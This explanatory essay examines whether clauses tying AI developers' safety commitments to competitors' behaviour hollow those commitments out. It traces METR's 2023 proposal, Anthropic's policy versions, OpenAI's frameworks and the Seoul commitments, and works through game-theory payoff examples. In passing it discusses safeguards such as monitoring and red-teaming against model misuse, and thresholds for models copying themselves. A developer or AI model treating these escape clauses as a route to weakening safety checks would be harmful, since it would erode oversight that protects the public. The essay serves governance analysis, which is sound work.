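# Do escape clauses tied to competitors' behavior hollow out voluntary AI safety commitments?

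## What the commitments promise and what a competitor clause changes

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Since September 2023 several of these companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and which safeguards it then applies. Safeguards are measures against the misuse, theft or loss of control of a model, such as filters on its answers, limits on who may use it, security around its files, and monitoring. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organization that proposed such policies.

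In some frameworks, the developer promises a safeguard or a delay, but the promise weakens or lapses if competitors behave in a certain way. Critics think this condition makes the promise meaningless, while defenders think a developer can't honestly make the promise without it.

### A threshold and what it triggers

Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

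OpenAI tests the model before release to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. Some of the questions cover the making of a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to fix failed laboratory steps. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. If the committee judges that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards against misuse in place before it offers the model to outsiders, and it must tighten security around the model itself. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse such requests and withstand attempts to trick it, watching for users who get through anyway, or restricting access to people OpenAI trusts.

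One way for a model to reach the higher threshold, "Critical," is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. At that threshold, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. A halt is a much heavier burden than filters and monitoring, which take engineering time and annoy some customers, because a company that stops for an unknown length of time could lose its place among the leading developers.

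### Who holds a company to its framework

The company that makes a commitment mostly decides how to apply and change it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) as a voluntary framework. The company's chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

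In October 2024, for example, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own compliance and disclosed a handful of lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The late testing was trivial, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it, but the same company wrote the rule, found the breach, assessed it and changed the rule. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was also revising its rules in August 2026, after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

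Outsiders do have some role. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR notes, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still write the framework themselves.

### Three ways to write competitors into a promise

The simplest promise is a unilateral commitment, which applies regardless of what a developer's competitors do. A competitor clause is framework text that makes a developer's safeguards or restraint depend on what other developers do. Suppose company A has promised not to release a model above some threshold until a filter against weapons questions works well, and the filter is not ready. What A must do now depends on which clause its framework contains.

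A clause of the kind OpenAI adopted in 2025 lets a company weaken its safeguard requirements if a rival lacks those safeguards. If company A's filter falls short of its own requirement and a rival, B, releases an equally dangerous model with hardly any filter, A may lower the requirement and release its model with the filter it has. OpenAI's clause sets conditions, including that the company stay more protective than the rival, so A would still need stronger safeguards than B's.

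A lead condition is a clause under which a developer slows down only if it believes it is clearly ahead of competitors. Anthropic's applies to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Under a promise like this, Company A waits while Company B is far behind but may stop waiting once B catches up, even if B has been careful throughout.

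Under a matching pledge, a developer promises to adopt a safety measure because, or once, another developer has adopted it. If B releases a model with a better filter than A ever promised, A now owes something extra. Anthropic has made a mild and a demanding version of this pledge:

- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could introduce it at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to equal it. It will not necessarily delay a model to do so.
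- If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will meet or exceed their overall level of protection, and it will delay until it can.

The demanding version is hard to set off, since a single careless competitor is enough to keep it from applying.

Compared with a unilateral commitment to the same safeguards, a permission to weaken safeguards and a lead condition both loosen restraint, and people call either one an escape clause. A matching pledge tightens restraint. Compared with no promise at all, even a lead condition is a restraint, so the starting level matters as much as the clause. Williams and Freund make this point about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI. Under the old policy,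 the company started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did less. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. If rivals are careless, the two policies might lead to much the same safeguards, but under the old one Anthropic would have had to invoke a clause to weaken its safeguards.

Each of these clauses allows a company to be more careful than the text requires. Anthropic states that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments do not cover.

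### Marginal risk and racing pressure

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of the models others have already released. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term for models that do more than offer "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools." If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, withholding another one protects few people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose files the public can download, but notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model's risk with that of existing models. A developer that claims a low marginal risk may therefore have few measurements to support the claim.

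The added risk a company reports also depends on the baseline. For its "High" biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, which is a fixed baseline. Under its competitor clause, it compares the model with whatever rivals have released, so the baseline changes as they release new models. Suppose company B releases a model slightly more dangerous than company A's last one, A responds with one slightly more dangerous again, and this continues for two years. Each company can truthfully report a small added risk every time while the total risk grows. Williams and Freund also worry that reports may be less truthful, because a company that needs a low marginal risk in order to proceed has an incentive to find one.

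Racing pressure is the loss of customers, staff, funding or influence that a developer expects, rightly or wrongly, if it slows down and others do not. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of them and labeled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. The dispute was about permitted uses, not capability thresholds, but in both cases a developer that holds back can lose customers to a rival. In the following days Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so restraint may win some customers while it loses others.

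Marginal risk and racing pressure are different justifications for an escape clause. A company that cites marginal risk is claiming that its safeguard no longer does much good, while one that cites racing pressure is claiming that keeping the safeguard would put it too far behind its competitors, however much good the safeguard does.

### The two positions

Critics argue that a safety promise matters when keeping it puts a developer at a disadvantage, which happens mostly when rivals don't accept the same constraints. A clause that releases the developer at that point leaves a promise that binds only when it is easy to keep. It also gives the least careful company influence over safeguards at every company with such a clause, so safeguards can weaken step by step to a level nobody chose. The company that wants to be released also judges whether the condition holds, usually with incomplete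 information about its rivals. An unconditional promise is useful even under strain. Williams and Freund point out that breaking one would attract public scrutiny and possibly regulators, while an actual pause would be a credible sign that the company takes the danger seriously and might move others to act. Critics also argue that the pressure to race is not inevitable. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Axios that the companies had brought the race on themselves by stalling regulation for years. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, as saying that competitive pressure rather than safety governs the company's decisions.

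Defenders of competitor clauses start from the fact that the public bears the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the rest go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. On this view, stopping regardless of what competitors do may help nobody, and a company under enough pressure will break a promise to do so or argue its way around it. Defenders would rather the company state the real condition, so that governments and competitors know what would make it do more. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy implied that certain capability levels would require safeguards he saw no way to build in time without a pause, potentially of years. He thinks this created pressure to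 distort risk assessments, since everyone involved had a reason to conclude that a model had not reached the level. He also argues that a framework can work without being ironclad, because companies dislike falling short of a standard they have published. He believes that Anthropic's defenses against users seeking help with weapons are stronger than they would have been without something very much like its policy.

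### Text, conduct and outcome

A competitor clause raises three questions: whether it changes what the text requires, whether it changes what the developer does, and whether it makes the world safer. People on both sides often treat these as one question, but answering one settles little about the others.

Readers disagree about what the text requires. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's earlier policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which made all its commitments conditional in principle. Many people nonetheless took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. In 2026, commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were still arguing over whether the original idea had ever implied a pause that did not depend on others. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue for a more radical reading of OpenAI's document, which they state in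 their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. If they are right, a competitor clause takes away less than it seems to, because the text guaranteed little to begin with.

Changing the text of a commitment may not change what a company does. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under its old promise, and they note that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards when it dropped that promise. A clause's effect can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without it. A clause that no company has invoked may have had no effect, or it may have shaped plans for years because managers knew it was there. The most informative cases are those in which a rival's behavior met the condition, or nearly did, and the developer had to make a choice that disadvantaged it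 in some way.

Whether the world is safer also depends on rivals, governments and would-be attackers. A company might weaken a filter and add almost no risk, because the same help is already available to download. Keeping a demanding promise might do harm, if the careful company really does lose its influence, or a great deal of good, if its pause brings regulation sooner. Williams and Freund add that other companies may treat one developer's weaker commitments as an excuse to weaken their own. Much of this is still a forecast. Anthropic concedes in the July 2026 version of its policy that the situation it most fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others press on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen."

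## 2023 and 2024: the first escape clauses

METR proposed safety frameworks and also an escape clause for them. It published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on September 26, 2023, under its earlier name, ARC Evals. METR wanted each developer to decide in advance when it would be unsafe to continue scaling, meaning to keep making its models more capable, and to be prepared to pause if a model passed that limit before the protections were ready. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might call for an indefinite pause, because adequate protections could depend on scientific advances with no predictable timeline.

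### METR's conditions for going on

METR saw how this could backfire. Careful developers might slow down while "incautious AI developers move forward as fast as they can," and the policies would then have increased the risk. It suggested that developers write some flexibility into their policies, so that "in some scenarios they may continue scaling themselves." A developer that wanted to use this permission would have to meet several conditions:

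1. It believes that the risk from other developers' continued scaling is unacceptably high. A rival that is merely ahead, or merely winning customers, doesn't meet this condition.
2. It has "exhausted other avenues" for preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation.
3. While it continues, it keeps working with governments on immediate limits that would apply to every developer, itself included.
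4. It tells its employees, its board and government authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling "is no longer safe." It makes clear that the catastrophic risk is immediate, not hypothetical, and that its own systems are part of it.
5. It is accountable for the decision to proceed.

The admission is the most unusual of these conditions, and I think it is the main deterrent to using the escape clause. A company that told a government its products were an immediate catastrophic risk would invite regulation and resignations. METR expected developers to put effort into protective measures "to avoid having to explicitly move forward with dangerous AI." Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the post, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of his goals in 2023 was to create "forcing functions" that would make companies work on safeguards with urgency. A company feels little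 of that urgency if it can leave its policy quietly, but having to make a humiliating admission preserves some of it.

METR's wording did not list the public among those a developer must notify, and it named nobody outside the company to judge whether the developer had exhausted the other avenues. It also did not explain why one more developer scaling unsafely would make the world safer, leaving developers to make that case themselves.

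### Anthropic's emergency exception

Anthropic's first policy, which METR had advised on, took effect on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's post. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. It would then need much stronger security and protection against misuse.

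Anthropic attached a strict promise to these levels. It would pause scaling, delay releases, or both whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. If a test suggested that a model was close to the next level and the required security wasn't ready, staff would stop the training run and investigate. If they confirmed the danger, training would not resume until the security was in place. Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training." This is useful because a company that can't afford to stop has a strong incentive to conclude that it doesn't need to. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints."

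Anthropic put the exception in the rules for updating the policy. It wrote that in a situation of "extreme emergency," it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions." Its example was a "clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, in a case where AI would help with the defense. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with government authorities, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

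An ordinary commercial competitor would hardly meet that description, so Anthropic's exception was narrower than METR's. Anthropic also justified continuing on the grounds that AI would help stop the bad actor. But its exception was weaker in other respects. Anthropic did not promise to try everything else before loosening its rules, or to admit that its own models had become unsafe. The rogue state was also only an example, so Anthropic could decide what counted as an "extreme emergency".

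In a separate footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic rejected the marginal-risk argument. It measured a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems, so a careless rival could not make Anthropic's own model count as less dangerous. A model could drop to a lower level if defenses improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but information from other companies' language models did not count. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom," and it wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Only the policy's emergency exception took a rival's behavior into account.

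### The footnote of October 2024

Thirteen months later Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a broader one. It appears in version 2.0 of the policy, effective October 15, 2024, in a footnote to the sentence about who approves policy changes. The footnote covers the possibility that another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass, a Capability Threshold" without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and that this poses "a serious risk for the world." Because its own contribution to the danger would then be small, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." If it did, it would admit how much danger AI systems posed overall, its own among them, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to bring that danger down to an acceptable level through regulation.

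| | METR, September 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behavior counts | Other developers in general | A clearly bad actor, for example a rogue state | Any other frontier developer |
| How serious the danger must be | Unacceptably high risk | Imminent global catastrophe is likely | Serious risk for the world |
| Reason for proceeding | None given | AI helps with the defense | Anthropic adds little to the risk |
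| Duty beforehand | Exhaust other avenues, including advocacy | Consult government authorities | Usual approval for a change of policy |
| What the developer discloses | That its scaling is no longer safe | The case for loosening, as far as possible | The overall risk, its own systems included |
| Continuing duty | Work for limits on all developers | None given | Press the US government to regulate |

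The 2024 revision made the exception easier to use. Suppose a well-known American company was about to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, with filters much weaker than Anthropic required of itself. In 2023, Anthropic would have had to call that company something like a rogue state to loosen its own rules. In 2024, it could loosen them before the release if it judged that the company was about to cross the threshold without equivalent safeguards and that this was a serious risk.

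Under the 2023 exception, Anthropic would consult government officials about its plan before loosening any safeguards, and they might object. The 2024 footnote drops this consultation. It requires Anthropic to argue for regulation when it decides to lower safeguards, but since lobbying can take years, the safeguards could be gone long before any regulation passes. METR had put intensive advocacy first, with unsafe scaling only if that failed.

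The justification changed the most. "Because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" is a marginal-risk argument, and it relies on the comparison with rivals that Anthropic had ruled out a year earlier. Version 2.0 dropped the 2023 footnote about a race to the bottom but kept some of its protection. Anthropic now judged whether a model had reached the weapons threshold by comparing it with the online resources available in 2023, and competitors' later models could not change that baseline. Those models could affect only the level of protection Anthropic required once its own model had crossed the threshold.

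Another possible escape clause was less obvious. Before releasing a model that had crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to show through red-teaming (having experts attack the safeguards) that attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools." Anthropic did not specify whether those tools included a rival's badly protected model. If they did, weak safeguards elsewhere would make this test easier to pass without anyone invoking the footnote.

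The new exception was more demanding in some ways. Unlike the old one, it required Anthropic to campaign for regulation and to acknowledge the risk from its own systems. A written capability threshold is also a clearer trigger than recklessness, although Anthropic could seldom test a rival's unreleased model to see whether it had reached one. Because the footnote belongs to the rules on changing the policy, Anthropic would presumably have needed its board's approval to lower a safeguard. It would also have had to publish the new text before the change took effect, so it could not easily have lowered the safeguard in secret.

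The exception was easy to miss, however. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes, from new thresholds to less frequent testing, but not the competitor footnote. It describes the new version as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Somebody who read only the summary and the changelog would have thought the promise was unconditional. That impression became part of the 2026 quarrel over whether Anthropic had let people think its promise was binding.

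The wording then stayed the same for more than a year. Anthropic kept it in version 2.1 in March 2025, where it became footnote 17, and in version 2.2 that May. But version 2.1 added another weapons threshold, for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programs, which a competitor might also cross first.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI had already made a promise in its 2018 Charter that depended on a competitor, but that promise required more restraint instead of less. OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting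 it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

This is nearly the opposite of a lead condition, which restrains a company only while it is ahead. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing if a careful rival was winning the race. A careless rival would release OpenAI from this promise too, leaving it free to race as hard as it liked, even though the promise was never about safeguards.

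The promise is also vague. OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close that rival is to AGI, and it planned to settle the details in case-by-case agreements, which the rival would have to accept. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, which gave the company a reason not to step aside. OpenAI still presented the clause as a serious constraint. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome, along with the cap on its shareholders' returns.

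In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), without the commitment to step aside. Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That might still involve a pause, but OpenAI would no longer be giving up its own project to help somebody else's. Desmarais (2026) reported the omission for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. The new statement did not formally withdraw the commitment, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but I would not put much weight on it.

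### The Seoul commitments

None of the eight numbered commitments that sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, contains an emergency clause or an exception for competitors' behavior. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. "In the extreme," the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

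The UK government publicized the promise in its press release. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and the lead author of an international scientific report on AI safety, singled it out for praise, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati companies as well as the large American ones, so many of the rivals a careful developer might have cited as an excuse had just made the same promise.

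But the companies had other ways out. Each would set its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government, and decide whether its safeguards kept the risk below them. The companies could base a threshold on capabilities, on estimates of risk or on "other relevant risk factors," so they could measure a model's risk against what rivals had already released. They also stated that their approaches "may evolve in the future," so a company that found its promise too hard to keep could raise the threshold as long as it explained the change publicly.

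In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that version 2.0 of its policy, which contains the competitor footnote, helped to satisfy its Seoul commitments. Suppose Anthropic had used the footnote to release a dangerous model with weaker safeguards because a rival had none. If the model's risk was above the level Anthropic had called intolerable, the Seoul commitments would have forbidden the release. Anthropic could have argued that its model added little to the risk, which therefore stayed tolerable, or it could have changed its threshold and explained why. The Seoul wording allows both. So I think the lack of a competitor exception in the Seoul commitments is less significant than it seems, since a company with this much control over the definitions doesn't really need one.

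Most signatories had not yet written a framework to compare with the promise. METR surveyed them in August 2024 and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies before Seoul.

### The argument about pausing alone

Few of the people who promoted these policies in 2023 claimed that one company stopping by itself would make AI safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. On October 26, a month after its post appeared, it edited the passage on this point because readers worried that it would seem to recommend such policies in place of regulation, and to treat a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve a global one. METR claimed only that companies could adopt these policies quickly, without waiting for a law, and that regulators could later learn from the tests and procedures the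 companies had tried.

METR also hoped to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. People who wanted a moratorium could support a policy that would stop development once tests found dangerous capabilities, and people who thought the worry premature could support it because development would continue until then. This compromise works only if the tests are good, which METR admitted was not assured. An escape clause further weakens the policy's appeal to people who wanted a moratorium, because the pause may end if other companies keep going.

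Some advocates of an immediate pause were unimpressed by the new policies, and supporters responded. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post from that autumn, an Anthropic researcher welcomed pause advocacy for building public support for regulation but objected that it lacked "any sort of coherent policy position." The researcher thought good responsible scaling policies were a concrete proposal and basically necessary as a first step. The objection has some merit, because a demand to pause AI leaves open who has to stop and when they may start again. A framework with thresholds specifies both for the company that adopts it, but not for its competitors.

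*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post written after the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, made nearly the opposite complaint. It argued that no developer had shown anything close to a responsible policy on which models it was willing to train, and that Anthropic's policy was closer to one on deployment, for deciding how to release a model that was already safe to build and test. This criticism seems too harsh, since Anthropic's policy did promise to stop training runs, but it is fairer as a warning about the promise's limits. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, the level after next, and the protections it required before training an ASL-3 model were mostly meant to prevent the model's theft.

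Another way to deal with careless rivals was to have them pause too. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, examined how frontier developers could coordinate a pause if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and whether such a scheme would be desirable and feasible. If it worked, the company that found the danger would not have to choose between stopping alone and carrying on, so it would have much less need for an escape clause. But every important developer would have to take part, and a company cannot arrange that by rewriting its own policy.

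Karnofsky (2024) gave the idea a simpler name in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He presented if-then commitments as a way to prepare for the risks of AI "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology." He argued that people did not have to agree that the risks were imminent, only that certain safeguards would be necessary if certain capabilities arrived. He was also looking beyond voluntary promises by companies, the focus of most discussion until then, to a general framework that others might use.

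That December, Karnofsky (2024) summarized the commitment in a short formula: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and "if needed, we'll delay AI deployment." He did not mention competitors in it, although Anthropic had published its competitor footnote two months earlier and the METR post that Karnofsky helped to frame had included a whole section on what a developer should do if others rushed ahead.

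## The case for and against conditional promises, worked through in numbers

Karnofsky's formula leaves open what a developer does if a rival has reached the same threshold and carried on without safeguards. An example with two firms shows how much depends on the answer. The numbers are made up to illustrate the arguments.

### Two firms and a penalty

Firms A and B each have a dangerous model and can keep or drop its safeguards. The scores stand for whatever a firm cares about, including revenue, staff, influence and its share of the damage from an accident.

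| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A drops | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

B chooses first, and A sees B's choice before choosing. Without any promises, A drops its safeguards whatever B does, because it gets 8 instead of 6 if B keeps its safeguards and 3 instead of 1 if B drops them. B can work this out, so it drops its safeguards too and gets 3 instead of 1. Both firms end up with 3, although each would get 6 if both kept their safeguards. Game theorists call this pattern of scores a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to AI companies, though Karnofsky denies that the present race is one.

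Now suppose A publicly promises to keep its safeguards, while B still promises nothing. If A breaks its promise, it incurs a penalty F, which might be lost customers, resignations or trouble with a regulator. An unconditional promise applies whatever B does, while a conditional one applies only if B keeps its safeguards. Under a conditional promise, A therefore incurs no penalty for dropping its safeguards after B has dropped its own.

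| A's promise | F | If B keeps | If B drops | What B does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 3 | A keeps (6 beats 5) | A keeps (1 beats 0) | Drops | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| Conditional | 3 | A keeps (6 beats 5) | A drops (3 beats 1) | Keeps | A gets 6, B gets 6 |
| Unconditional | 1 | A drops (7 beats 6) | A drops (2 beats 1) | Drops | A gets 2, B gets 3 |
| Conditional | 1 | A drops (7 beats 6) | A drops (3 beats 1) | Drops | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

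A penalty of 3 is enough to make A keep an unconditional promise, so B can drop its safeguards and get 8, knowing that A won't respond. A then gets 1, less than if it had promised nothing. Under a conditional promise, B gets 6 if it keeps its safeguards and 3 if it drops them, so it keeps them. The defenders' simplest argument is that the condition gives a rival that would otherwise drop its safeguards a reason to keep them.

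With a penalty of 1, both promises fail. A gains 2 by dropping its safeguards, whatever B has done, so a penalty below 2 can't hold it to either promise. B knows that A will drop its safeguards even if B keeps its own, so B drops them first. A condition therefore only determines which behavior the penalty enforces, and the penalty must still be large enough to enforce it.

More elaborate models also rely on a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. In its model, competing teams can commit to each other to act safely, and violators face punishment. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that voluntary commitments of this kind produce high levels of socially beneficial behavior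 under all the conditions modeled. But the participants accept sanctions in advance, which most AI developers have not done in their frameworks.

Defenders of conditional promises complain that careless rivals will exploit unconditional ones and that companies under pressure will break them. In this example, the two complaints can't both be true of the same promise. Suppose A earns −1 instead of 1 when it is the only firm with safeguards. With a penalty of 3, A would now break an unconditional promise if B dropped its safeguards, because breaking it earns 0 and keeping it earns −1. A would still keep the promise if B kept its safeguards. B foresees this and keeps them. The unconditional promise works like a conditional one because B doesn't believe A would keep its safeguards alone. Writing the condition down still helps, because B doesn't have to guess what A would do, and A avoids the penalty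 if B drops its safeguards anyway.

### What makes a promise binding

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, but who wants to pay only $16,000. Saying so isn't persuasive, since the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Above that price, he would gain at most $4,000 from buying the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would do better to walk away. If the seller can see the bet and the buyer can't get out of it, the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing the idea at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

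A's penalty serves the same purpose as the $5,000. Schelling also distinguished this kind of commitment from a simple warning. When a firm threatens to cut its price if a competitor does, he wrote, the threat is "no more than a communication of one's own incentives." A gives the same kind of warning when it says it will drop its safeguards if B does, because it would want to drop them in that case anyway. A binds itself only when it promises to keep its safeguards if B does, because it could get a payoff of 8 by breaking that promise. An escape clause without a firm promise is only a warning. It may honestly describe what the company would do, but it doesn't change what the company does.

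Schelling thought that pledging one's reputation was a powerful way to make a commitment, and sometimes the only one. The pledge works only if people can see both the original promise and what happened afterward. He also warned that an "out," such as a way to make the final settlement hard to compare with the original demand, weakens the commitment. In one of his examples, a buyer's agent can't give way even if he wants to, because he has strict instructions from a board of directors that can't meet again for several months. An AI developer's leaders are in nearly the opposite position, because the board that approved the safety framework can meet and approve another.

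Conditions also make a promise less convincing, even when a company uses them honestly. Schelling observed that a negotiator can hold firm more convincingly on a principle than on a number such as $2.07½ an hour. "We do not release this kind of model without this safeguard" is such a principle, whereas "We keep our safeguards above our rivals'" sets a level that moves and that outsiders may be unable to work out.

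### Trust and repeated play

In the example, A watches B and then responds, but real developers often choose at about the same time. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyzed that situation when all three worked at OpenAI. They identified five things that make a company more likely to invest in safety when its competitors might not:

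- It is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- It expects more from mutual cooperation (the 6 in the example).
- It loses less if it cooperates alone (the 1).
- It gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation (the 8).
- It expects mutual defection to be worse (the 3).

Trust alone doesn't change the best choice under the scores above. If A thinks B will keep its safeguards with probability p, A expects a score of 1 + 5p from keeping its own and 3 + 5p from dropping them. Dropping them is better by 2 however much A trusts B.

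Trust starts to matter once both firms make conditional promises with a penalty of 3. A still expects 1 + 5p from keeping, but only 3 + 2p from dropping, since it now incurs the penalty whenever B keeps. Keeping is therefore better if p is above two thirds. The firms can settle into both keeping their safeguards or both dropping them, depending on how confident they are in each other. If a rumor lowers each firm's confidence in the other from 70% to 60%, both drop. Askell and colleagues describe trust as prone to virtuous and vicious cycles of this kind, and argue that companies can strengthen it by being open about their intentions and actions.

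Another approach reduces what someone loses by cooperating alone. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes a pledge under which researchers would quit only if enough of their colleagues had also signed. No one would have to quit first to find out whether others would follow. But the pledge may never take effect, and if it did, researchers would have to trust each other to leave.

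Repetition can also take the place of a formal penalty. Suppose A and B choose again with each new generation of models, and each keeps its safeguards until the other drops them, then drops its own permanently. A firm that drops first gains 2 immediately, because it gets 8 instead of 6, but loses 3 in every later round. It gains nothing overall if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. The condition itself provides the penalty, because a firm that drops its safeguards loses the other's restraint, even if neither firm has promised anything.

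Suppose a firm can hide its actions for an extra round. It then gets the 8 twice before its rival responds, which raises the required weight on the future from 40% to about 63%. A conditional policy works less well the longer it takes to find out whether the condition has been met.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a richer version of this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which eventually means advancing together no faster than safety does.

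What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is and on three other quantities. Safety advances at a speed g, as a share of the maximum speed of development. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety line exactly as unattractive as it really is. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the results are as follows:

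- Below an effective hazard of 0.5, or (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Firms starting level at the safety line can't sustain permanent pacing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 1, or (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but constant racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, the leader gains by slowing for a while.

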